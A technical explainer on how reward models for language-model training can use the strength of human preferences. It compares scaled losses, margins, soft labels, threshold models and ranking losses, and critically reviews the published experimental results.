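*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better (called "significantly better" in other datasets). If a pair with the top rating already has a score gap of 2, the weight of 3 raises its loss from 0.13 to 0.38 and the push toward a larger gap from 0.12 to 0.36. This is like listing the pair three times in the data, except that all three copies go into a single update.

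A weight doesn't change the ideal gap if every judge gives the same rating. Suppose 90% of judges prefer response A and all the judges call the difference significant. A weight of 3 triples the loss on votes for either response, so the ideal gap is still 2.20, the log-odds. A margin of 3 would raise it to 5.08.

Scaling the loss does change the ideal gap when the two sides' preferences differ in strength. Suppose half the judges find A significantly better and the other half find B slightly better. A significant preference counts three times as much as a slight one, so the loss is lowest where 3 · sigmoid(−g) = sigmoid(g), which puts A ahead by ln 3, or 1.10. The same thing can happen across pairs. If detailed answers win 70% of similar comparisons, always slightly, and lose the other 30% significantly, the plain loss favors them by 0.85. The scaled loss gives their wins a total weight of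 0.7 and their losses 0.9, so it favors the less detailed answers by 0.25. A developer may want that result, but it lowers accuracy on held-out comparisons, which counts every pair equally.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* argues for scaling over margins by comparing the losses at particular gaps. For a pair with the highest preference-strength rating and a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The researchers worry that the higher loss on a correctly ordered pair could lead the model away from correct predictions. But the margin loss pushes that pair further in the right direction, so any harm has to come through other pairs that depend on the same parameters. The difference between the losses is more important for confident mistakes. If a pair with the same rating has a gap of −3, the push is 1.0 under the margin loss and 2.9 under the scaled loss, so scaling puts much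 more of the training effort into serious mistakes.

Scaling the loss by preference strength also magnifies annotators' mistakes. If an annotator picks the wrong response and gives it the top rating, the weight triples the loss for that pair. The researchers still expect scaling to be fairly robust, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, which get the smallest weight.

### Soft labels

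A soft label replaces "this one won" with a probability p that it wins:

loss = −p · log sigmoid(g) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−g)

The push is p − sigmoid(g), which is zero when the model's predicted probability equals p. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four ratings, from significantly better down to negligibly better, with labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The ideal gaps, where the push is zero, are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Unlike the other losses so far, a loss with soft labels pushes the gap back down once it passes the ideal.

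However, a soft label treats a weak preference as if it were disagreement among judges. A label of 0.75 is correct if a quarter of judges would choose the other response. If everyone agrees that the first response is slightly better, the true log-odds are very large, but the soft label holds the gap at 1.10. When 90% of judges prefer A and all judges call the difference significant, the labels average 0.86 and the ideal gap falls from 2.20 to 1.82.

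Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), calculate the soft label from the difference m between the two responses' quality ratings:

p = sigmoid(γ · m)

The ideal score gap is then γ · m, which is proportional to the difference in ratings. With γ = 0.3, a difference of 3 points on a ten-point scale gives a label of 0.71, and a difference of 9 gives 0.94. The researchers chose γ based on validation accuracy. Despite its name, MMPO doesn't subtract a margin inside the loss.

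The reward models used GPT-4's ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset. On RewardBench, soft labels raised the average from 63.6 to 65.7 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 73.3 to 74.6 for one with 7 billion. The larger model gained 5.3 points on hard chat prompts but lost 6.1 on reasoning. In best-of-N sampling on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the smaller soft-label model picked worse answers than the plain one with N = 16 and N = 64. It picked better answers only with N = 256 (5.28 against 5.16).

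One of their tests suggests that the ratings helped beyond the effect of softening the labels. Giving every pair the same soft label lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.12, while labels based on ratings raised it to 7.53. That test used policies trained with DPO, so it's only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Threshold models

A threshold model divides the score gap into ranges, one for each rating, and learns the thresholds between them. Statisticians have long used this approach, called ordinal regression, for ordered answers such as star ratings. Suppose a model has learned thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 then corresponds to "about equal", 0.5 to 1.5 to "slightly better", 1.5 to 3 to "better", and anything above 3 to "significantly better".

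Annotators are inconsistent, so the model gives every rating some probability. In the version called ordered logit, the probability of a rating whose range runs from a to b is

P = sigmoid(b − g) − sigmoid(a − g)

and the loss is minus its logarithm. At a gap of 2, the probabilities are as follows.

| Rating | Range of score gap | Probability at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | above 3 | 27% |
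| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 35% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 11% |
| Other response better, at any strength | below −0.5 | 8% |

The top range has no upper end, so its probability simplifies to sigmoid(g − 3). For a "significantly better" pair, the threshold model's loss therefore equals the margin loss with a margin of 3, which the model learns from the data. The margin loss leaves the remaining 73% of the probability unassigned, which inflates the gaps, while the threshold model divides it among the other ratings. For a "better" pair, the threshold model's loss is lowest at a gap of 2.25, the middle of that rating's range, and rises if the gap grows further, unlike the margin loss.

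The next table follows one "significantly better" pair through each loss. A negative number is a push toward a smaller gap.

| Score gap | Plain loss | Scaled, weight 3 | Soft label, 0.95 | Threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

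The ranges limit the gaps only if the thresholds are fixed. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies inside its correct range, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. For example, a "better" pair at a gap of 2.25 has a loss of 1.03. Multiplying everything by 10 changes the gap to 22.5 and the range to 15 to 30, and the loss falls to 0.001. Pairs in the wrong range counteract this growth because their loss rises. The same multiplication raises the loss of a "better" pair at a gap of 1 from 1.35 to 5.01.

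When the researchers left the thresholds unrestricted, they grew throughout training, even though real training data always contains some pairs in the wrong range. The researchers therefore added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This penalty also limits the scores, because most gaps have to stay near their ranges. With the penalty, scores on held-out data settled between about 0 and 2 for preferred responses and between about −2 and −1 for rejected ones.

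### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the plain, margin and scaled losses with regression, which trains the model to predict each response's rating separately. Its loss is the squared difference between the score and the rating, so responses rated 4 and 1 would ideally get scores of 4 and 1, a gap of 3. These scores have a fixed zero point, so a developer can compare them across prompts.

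To compare regression fairly with pairwise losses, the researchers had the same annotators rate each response separately and rate how strongly they preferred one of the two. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The researchers trained two models with each pairwise loss, one starting from the original language model and one from the finished regression model.

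| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss performed best both times and was the only one that improved on the regression model. Compared with the plain loss in the first column, it scored 3.2 points higher on hard chat prompts and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning. The researchers conclude that the choice between regression and pairwise training matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations.

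Scaling won both comparisons, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates and reported the saved version of the model with the highest RewardBench score. They therefore used the same benchmark to choose the models and to compare them, so some of the 1.2-point lead may be luck in that choice. They also report only one run per setting.

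Cleaning the ratings mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely and pairs whose average was a tie. Keeping the widely disputed pairs lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3.

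Rating the comparison directly also gave information that the separate ratings lacked. The two kinds of rating were closely correlated (0.90), but when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training with the scaled loss on differences between the helpfulness ratings, starting from the regression model, gave a score of 92.9, slightly below the regression model's.

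### Changing the loss without ratings

A new loss could also help merely because its shape suits training better, whether or not it uses ratings. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested seven alternatives to the plain loss, none of which used rated preference strength, on Gemma-2-27B. The plain loss had the highest RewardBench average, at 93.8. Dividing every gap by a constant gave 93.7, and focal loss, which gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the model, gave 93.6. A hinge loss with the same margin for every pair gave 93.3.

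Two of the alternatives did noticeably worse. One scored 92.3 using a squared error that pulls every gap toward the same value, which penalizes the model for separating a clear pair more widely than a close one. The other scored 87.6 and treated each response as good or bad without comparing the two responses in a pair.

These results don't test whether ratings help, since every pair got the same treatment, though they are sometimes relevant to arguments about margins. They show how much more the data mattered. The same language model scored only 88.1 when the researchers trained it on an existing collection of 700,000 pairs instead of their own 80,000.

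### Twelve comparisons of six losses

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest test of losses that use ratings. They trained reward models from three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Each run lasted 8 epochs, and they kept the version from each run with the best validation accuracy. They tested on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gives twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

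They compared the margin, scaled and soft-label losses with three threshold models. The symmetric version uses ordered logit with mirrored thresholds, so swapping the two responses only flips the sign of the rating. The asymmetric version learns the thresholds on each side separately, which could capture a bias toward one position. HelpSteer2 annotators did prefer the second response slightly more often (41.6% against 36.5%). The all-threshold version adds a penalty for every threshold that the score gap is on the wrong side of, so a prediction off by three levels is penalized more than one off by one.

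The averages below come from the paper's results for individual settings.

| Loss | Mean on RM-Bench | Mean on RewardBench | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Threshold, all-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |
| Threshold, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |

The symmetric model performs best overall, but not in every setting. With Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2, it scored highest on RM-Bench but 3.9 points below soft labels on RewardBench. Across all twelve settings, it beat the scaled loss by an average of 1.8 points, but more than half of that lead comes from one pair of reward models trained from Llama on HelpSteer2. Without that pair, the average lead is about 1 point.

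Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed and report no error bars. Two of their other results suggest that differences of this size could be due to chance. The symmetric and asymmetric models differ in only three thresholds, out of billions of parameters, but their averages differ by 3.5 points. The researchers take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, though unstable training could also explain it. They also moved ratings up or down by one level at random and retrained the model. RewardBench averages ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original ratings. They describe performance as "essentially unchanged", and by that standard most of the differences between losses are negligible too.

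The noise experiment also raises doubts about how much the exact ratings contribute. If moving every rating by one level hardly affects accuracy, most of the benefit may come from the direction of the preferences and a rough measure of their strength.

Some features of the design may have favored the threshold models. Only they had a penalty to tune, and the best value of λ varied by language model and dataset. Training for eight epochs may also have hurt the losses that let the gaps grow freely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that its pairwise models overfitted after one epoch on much the same data. But soft labels also limit the gaps, and the models trained with them had the lowest average, so the length of training can't fully explain the results.

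Ties may also have affected the results. The HelpSteer2 training set here had 8,677 pairs, while *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained on 6,766 after removing ties, and the difference matches the 22% of pairs that were tied. A threshold model learns from a tie that the score gap should be small. The margin and scaled losses need a winner in each pair, so a developer has to drop the ties or pick a winner arbitrarily.

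The published all-threshold formula treats a "slightly better" rating for the first response exactly like a tie. This is probably an indexing error, but if the code contains it too, the results understate what the method can do.

None of the twelve comparisons includes the plain loss, so they can't show whether using ratings helped at all. The plain loss appears only in a separate analysis of errors.

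### Are the threshold model's errors smaller?

That analysis used Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 and RewardBench. The plain model ordered 433 pairs incorrectly, and the symmetric threshold model ordered 282 incorrectly, or 35% fewer. The average score gap in favor of the wrong response in these pairs fell from 3.827 to 0.501. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the threshold model makes only low-confidence mistakes, on ambiguous pairs.

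The fall in error size doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers compared raw score gaps without normalizing them. The plain loss lets scores spread without limit, while the threshold penalty keeps them within a few points of zero. Multiplying all of the plain model's scores by 0.13 would also bring its average error down to 0.50, without changing how it ranks any pair.

The largest errors also suggest that the two models' errors have similar distributions on different scales. They were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the threshold model, roughly five times the average error in both cases. If the threshold model had specifically avoided severe mistakes, its largest errors should have shrunk more than its average error.

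A smaller scale can still be useful. An error of 3.8 means, if the scores are read as log-odds, that the plain model gave the wrong response a 98% probability of being better, which is badly miscalibrated. But a developer can fix this overconfidence by dividing the scores by a constant after training, and GRPO rescales the scores anyway.

The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it's better evidence for the threshold model. But it comes from one run of each method, and it's hard to reconcile with the main results. Making 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs is an accuracy of 90.6%, while the same model, data and loss average 84.3% in the main results. RewardBench's average gives small categories extra weight, which may explain some of the difference.

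### Can it predict the rating?

A threshold model can also predict which rating an annotator gave. Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact accuracy and 85% accuracy within one level on HelpSteer3's validation set. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, after 5 epochs of training, the figures are 29.7% and 72.5%. The paper's introduction mentions only the 85% figure and doesn't name the dataset.

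Both pairs of numbers need a baseline for comparison. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated 22% of pairs as ties and one response as slightly better in another 33%. Always predicting a tie would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55%. The threshold model beats this baseline, but not by much on exact ratings. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether the test lists the preferred response first in each pair. If it does, always predicting that the first response is slightly better would be exactly right about 33% of the time, which is more often than the model.

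The researchers also tested whether adding thresholds to a finished reward model would give the same predictions. They froze the margin, scaled and soft-label models and fitted thresholds to the models' score gaps on the training data. On the test pairs, the resulting predictions were within one level of the annotators' ratings only 37% to 49% of the time, worse than always predicting a tie.

Such poor results suggest a problem with how the thresholds were fitted. After 5 epochs, a model's gaps are probably much larger on its training pairs than on new pairs, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs are wrong for new ones. The margin model was within one level on 77.8% of training pairs and 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test, so it's still unclear whether a developer has to learn scores and thresholds together.

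### Scores from a fixed scale

The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the gaps finite in another way. It uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each digit when prompted to grade a response from 1 to 9. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. For example, if the preferred response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one is equally likely to get a 5 or a 7, the preferred response gets the higher grade with probability 0.75. Each response's final score is its average grade, here 7.5 and 6. Since every average lies between 1 and 9, no gap can exceed 8.

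This basic version uses no ratings. An extended version labels each response as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put its probability on scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. The labels of the two responses then indicate the preference strength, since a good response should score far above a bad one but only moderately above a normal one.

The paper compares both versions with the plain loss and with the scaled loss that it calls a margin loss. The weight is 1 if both responses have the same label, 3 if the labels are adjacent, and 10 if one response is good and the other is bad. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on role-play conversations, where human experts supplied the labels. The overall score averages pairwise accuracy with three measures of whether the model's highest- and lowest-scored responses were good or bad.

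| Method | Overall, role-play data | Overall, mixed data | Pairwise accuracy, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 63.5 | 66.3 | 73.8% |
| Scaled loss | 64.2 | 67.9 | 75.3% |
| Ordinal model, no quality labels | 64.3 | 68.1 | 74.4% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 | 75.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the scaled loss and the ordinal model with quality labels, because both use the labels. The ordinal model led by 1.2 points on role-play data and 2.3 on mixed data. Most of the lead on mixed data came from the measures based on the quality labels, and the lead in pairwise accuracy was only half a point. This makes sense, since the ordinal model learns absolute quality while the scaled loss learns only from differences.

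Lower-quality labels gave mixed results. GPT-4o supplied most of the labels for general prompts, with some manual corrections. Adding these labels to the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The researchers suspect the labels were noisy.

### Does any loss win consistently?

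No loss is consistently best. The scaled loss has the best record against the plain loss, scoring 0.7 to 1.6 points higher in all four comparisons described here, but those comparisons come from only two groups of researchers, and neither reports repeated runs. Its advantage over the margin loss is less certain. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found the scaled loss better both times with a 70-billion-parameter model, but when Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models on HelpSteer2, each loss did better in three of the six comparisons.

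Soft labels have produced even less consistent results. They beat the plain loss in both of Kim and colleagues' comparisons on RewardBench, but had the lowest average of the six losses that Afsharrad and colleagues tested. The symmetric threshold model did best in that test, though its lead over the scaled loss is small enough that it could be due to chance. To determine which loss works best, researchers would need to train reward models with each of these losses and the plain one on the same pairs, using several seeds and equal tuning effort for each loss.

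Until then, a developer with ratings is better off choosing a loss by the kind of score gap it produces. The scaled loss keeps the gap close to the log-odds when the annotators who prefer one response give ratings similar to those who prefer the other. Soft labels keep the gap finite even with one label per pair, and a threshold model can convert the gap back into a rating.

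## Where can preference strength come from when nobody rates it?

Developers can estimate preference strength from reward model scores, from annotators' behavior, or from extra labels that show which of two preferences is stronger. Each source has improved results in some experiments. The best-controlled of these gains came from using agreement among annotators, which added 3 points on RewardBench 2 but required four labels per pair.

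### Ten reward models

The margin has to come from other models, other pairs or a different output of the same model. Using the reward model's current score gap for a pair as that pair's margin doesn't work, because the push toward a larger gap is then 0.5 for every pair.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* uses other models. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with the data in a different order. The estimated strength of a preference is the average of the ten score gaps:

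strength = (gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gap₁₀) / 10

The estimated preference strength was 0.003 for a pair in which both responses to a request for a running routine asked what kind the user wanted. It was 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied one. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative estimate, meaning that the ten models on average gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on the annotator's label.

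To check the estimates, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by estimated strength, split them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the lowest group. So when an estimate is very negative, GPT-4 would probably reverse the label. The check is less informative about strength itself, because GPT-4 could agree with a slight preference that everyone shares as often as with a strong one.

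The estimates can also be used to filter data. The researchers split the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other groups produced useful models, but the strongest group did not produce the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly toward zero while its validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Keeping only the strongest preferences would therefore be a poor way to filter the data. Reversing the labels in the lowest two groups worked better than leaving them unchanged, so even those pairs contained usable information.

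For the strongest group, soft labels helped more than the margin, and using both helped most. These soft labels lowered the target probability by the same amount for every pair, so they limited score gaps without adding information about preference strength.

This method uses the estimated strength as the margin. The published formula places the margin outside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant to the loss and could not affect training. The researchers report that it had an effect, so their code probably subtracts it from the score gap as usual.

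Adding the margin to all the data did not stop the model from overfitting to wrong labels. Accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell, as it did with the plain loss. Both models' accuracy on the GPT-4 labels fluctuated considerably. Models trained with reversed or softened labels for the negative pairs were more stable on both sets. The estimates therefore seem more useful for finding wrong labels than for setting margins.

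### Margins from the model in training

Training ten extra reward models takes a lot of compute, so other methods take the margin from the model being trained. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* describes one, proposed by Bowen Qin, Duanyu Feng and Xi Yang in 2024, that uses the average score gap in the current training batch as the margin. If a batch has three pairs with gaps of 1, 2 and 6, the margin is 3. The pushes are then 0.88, 0.73 and 0.05, compared with 0.27, 0.12 and 0.002 under the plain loss. All pairs in the batch get the same margin, so it doesn't mark any preference as stronger than another. It mainly increases the push on pairs whose gaps are below average.

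Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use a different output of the same model. Their reward model judges chatbots that play characters, and it keeps the ability to generate text. They compare how probable the model finds each response:

m = fine-tuning loss on the rejected response − fine-tuning loss on the preferred response

The fine-tuning loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives the response, so the margin is large when the model is much more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. Fang and colleagues call this the act-adaptive margin. It rests on the assumption that a model that is better at playing a character is also better at judging the performance. To preserve the model's ability to play characters, they add the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the reward model's loss with a weight of 0.01.

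The published fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens, so response length can dominate the margin. If each token adds 1.5 to the loss, an 80-token rejected response and a 60-token preferred one give a margin of 30, ten times the largest margin in Llama 2. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of two qualities: consistency with the character's background and the character's attractiveness. The table gives the share of human labels that each model predicted correctly, averaged over familiar and new characters.

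| Training | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Margin and fine-tuning loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus data labeled by the model | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Fang and colleagues report that the whole method gains 13 points, of which the margin alone accounts for 8.5 on consistency and 6.4 on attractiveness. But their baseline, the plain model, was right only 50.8% and 52.0% of the time on new characters, barely better than guessing, so the margin might add much less to a well-trained reward model.

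### Larger margins for harder pairs

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual rule by giving the largest margins to pairs that are hard for the model to tell apart and small margins to clear preferences with wide score gaps. Its margins therefore measure difficulty, which is often the opposite of preference strength.

For every preferred response i and rejected response j in a batch, they calculate a cost:

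C_ij = γ · similarity + (1 − γ) · (1 − sigmoid(r_i − r_j))

The similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Setting γ to 0.5 worked best. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores have a cost of 0.70, while two with a similarity of 0.5 and a score gap of 3 have a cost of 0.27.

The costs then go into an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here each preferred response starts with an equal share of weight, and the algorithm moves all of it to the rejected responses at the lowest total cost. An extra term spreads the weight out somewhat. If T_ij is the weight moved from i to j, the margin for pair i is

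m_i = Σ_j T_ij · C_ij

This procedure may not measure the difficulty of individual pairs very well. Two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so moving weight between them adds a large penalty, and the solution with the lowest total penalty mostly avoids it. A pair's margin then depends largely on rejected responses to other prompts. It also depends on score differences between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined.

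The size of the margins is also puzzling. In a batch of 32 pairs, each response has 1/32 of the weight and no cost exceeds 1, so no margin can exceed about 0.03. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version that adds up a response's costs without the transport step. With an average cost of 0.5, its margins would be about 16. Both versions learned faster than the baselines and reached higher validation accuracy. That is hard to explain if their margins differed so much, so the code may rescale them.

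With 40,000 training pairs and a language model of 2 billion parameters, the method scored 74.1 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for the plain loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1. Li and colleagues took the baseline results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may have contributed. The advantage was much smaller with Llama-3.1-8B and the 80,000 Skywork pairs, where their model scored 92.1, against 91.8 for an existing Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Applying the method to a finished Skywork reward model raised its score from 92.5 to 94.4, but that model also received additional training.

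### Can a mistaken model set useful margins?

One objection to all these methods is that they are circular. If a reward model is wrong about a pair, it also sets the wrong margin, which can make the next model's mistake worse. Suppose ten reward models have all learned to favor long answers, and they estimate a preference strength of 4 for a pair in which the annotator only slightly preferred the longer answer. Once the new model's gap reaches 2, the plain loss widens it further with a gradient of size 0.12, but a margin of 4 raises that to 0.88. Averaging ten models reduces errors that depend on the order of the data, but not a bias that all ten learned from the same labels.

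The GPT-4 check in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* partly answers this objection, because GPT-4 was not one of the ten models and its labels still followed the estimates. But GPT-4 may share some of the models' biases, including a preference for long answers. The ten models also disagreed most at the two extremes, so the largest margins are among the least certain.

The margin also helped when Fang and colleagues tested their reward models against human labels, including on characters absent from training. Their method for adding data is less reassuring. The reward model scores unlabeled pairs, and the researchers add those with a high sum of score gap and margin to the next round of training. If the sum is low, they change the rejected response, usually to make it worse, before adding the pair. They leave the rest for a later round.

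Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds when training started with 2,250 labeled pairs. With 4,800 pairs, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but was back at 61.3% after four. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to noisy labels, as the circularity objection predicts.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 20,000 pairs with 20% label noise. It averaged 76.2% on three test sets, compared with 72.4% for the plain loss and 75.2% for the best alternative they tried. This is surprising because their margin should make wrong labels more harmful. If the model scores the wrongly rejected response higher, the gap is negative, which raises the cost and tends to raise the margin. The larger margin then pushes the model harder toward the wrong answer.

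Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the margins contain information about individual pairs, because varying the margins might help for other reasons, such as changing how quickly the model fits its training data. A direct test is to shuffle the margins among the pairs and train again. If the gain remains, it cannot have come from matching each pair with the right margin. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a control of this kind for ResponseRank, which infers preference strength from people's behavior.

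### Ranking comparisons by strength

People often choose faster when they have a strong preference. But response times also depend on the person, so 20 seconds may be quick for one annotator and slow for another. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as all those by one annotator, and uses the times to rank preference strength within each group. It uses only the order of the times, so one extremely long response time can't distort the result.

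The loss is based on the Plackett–Luce model, but the items in the ranking are whole comparisons, and each comparison's score is its score gap. At the bottom of every ranking is an anchor, an imaginary comparison with a fixed gap of 0. If the stronger of two preferences has gap g₁ and the weaker has gap g₂, the probability of the ranking is

P = e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) · e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

and the loss is −log P. Each 1 in the formula is the anchor, since e^0 = 1. Without the anchor, only the difference between the two gaps would matter, so a model could order both pairs wrongly, with gaps of −1 and −3, and pay no penalty for it. The anchor makes the loss lower when both gaps are positive.

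For a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to sigmoid(g), which gives the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Developers can therefore include comparisons whose strength they don't know.

If both gaps are 0, the push is 0.67 on the stronger comparison and 0.17 on the weaker one, compared with 0.5 on each under the plain loss. If both gaps have reached 3, the pushes are +0.51 and −0.44, so training widens the stronger gap and narrows the weaker one. A margin, by contrast, never narrows the gap of the pair it applies to. However, once the order is correct, no finite gap minimizes the ranking loss, which is also true of the plain loss.

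Kaufmann and colleagues measured distance learning on simulated data in which each group had its own speed, and grouping proved essential. When the better item always won, ranking comparisons within groups raised accuracy from 77.7% with the plain loss to 82.1%, but ranking all comparisons together lowered it to 73.3%.

### Agreement, stated strength and response time

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref. For each pair, they used one of its four annotations, chosen at random, as the training label. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three epochs and ran every experiment with 30 random seeds.

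The agreement signal uses all four annotations. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for one response from the votes for the other, and divides the result by four. If three annotators clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, agreement is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. Stated strength is the chosen annotator's rating of slight or clear, so it belongs with the explicit ratings covered earlier. Response time is how long that annotator spent on the pair. As a control, the researchers trained on random rankings of two comparisons.

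| Training | Held-out MultiPref pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, 2 epochs | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Plain loss, 3 epochs | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 75.4% (with half the data) | 55.6% |

Using agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the plain loss with the same number of epochs. It also matched the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The gains were mainly in safety, math and Ties, and the Ties score also depends on the size of the score gaps.

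Using stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). A third of the comparisons could not be paired with another that the same annotator had rated differently, so for those the method was the same as the plain loss. Kaufmann and colleagues also consider people's ratings of their own preferences noisy.

Response time was no better than a random ranking as a signal of preference strength. The recorded time also included rating strength, judging several qualities and justifying choices. Within a typical annotator's work, time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Response time might be a more useful signal in a simpler task with a single choice.

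The ranking loss has an effect even when the rankings are random and carry no information about strength. Random rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs by 1.3 points compared with three epochs of the plain loss, so the ranking loss seems to limit overfitting. But they lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.9 points, so the gain from agreement on that benchmark can't come from the shape of the loss alone.

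On MultiPref, stated strength beats the plain loss by 3 points if both train for three epochs, but the plain loss is slightly more accurate than stated strength if it stops after two. The plain loss gained from the third epoch on RewardBench 2, mainly in the category that checks whether answers stay on topic. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra epoch taught the model to recognize off-topic answers while it overfitted in other ways.

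They also used agreement to set soft labels for the Bradley–Terry loss, with a target of 0.5 + agreement/2. An agreement of 0.625 gives a target of 0.81. The RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The same information was more useful as a ranking, at least with these training settings. The researchers chose the settings partly by their effect on RewardBench 2, although they used the same ones for every method.

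ResponseRank also needs a fairly accurate signal. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, the method did worse than the plain loss. Rankings of only two comparisons were much less sensitive to this noise, but they gained less when the scores were accurate.

### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* collects a new kind of label. A judge sees two comparisons, A over B and C over D, and decides which preference is stronger. The two comparisons can come from different prompts. The current score gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

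loss = −log sigmoid(g_strong − g_weak)

If the stronger pair has a gap of 2 and the weaker pair has a gap of 1.5, the push on the stronger pair is 0.38, compared with 0.12 under the plain loss. The judge decides which pair gets the margin, but its size still comes from the model's own scores, so the method only partly avoids the circularity problem.

Training treats g_weak as a fixed number (a stop-gradient). Without the stop-gradient, the model could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker gap as easily as by widening the stronger one. It could make the weaker gap negative, reversing a preference that the judge never disputed. ResponseRank avoids this with its anchor. The published ChARM loss has no stop-gradient on its margin, so the model could reduce the margin by making preferred responses less probable. The added fine-tuning loss works against this, which may be one reason it improved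 accuracy.

The method clips the margin to between 0 and 10. If the model orders the weaker pair wrongly, that pair's score gap is negative, and clipping raises the margin to 0, which leaves the plain loss. The method computes margins with a slowly updated copy of the model.

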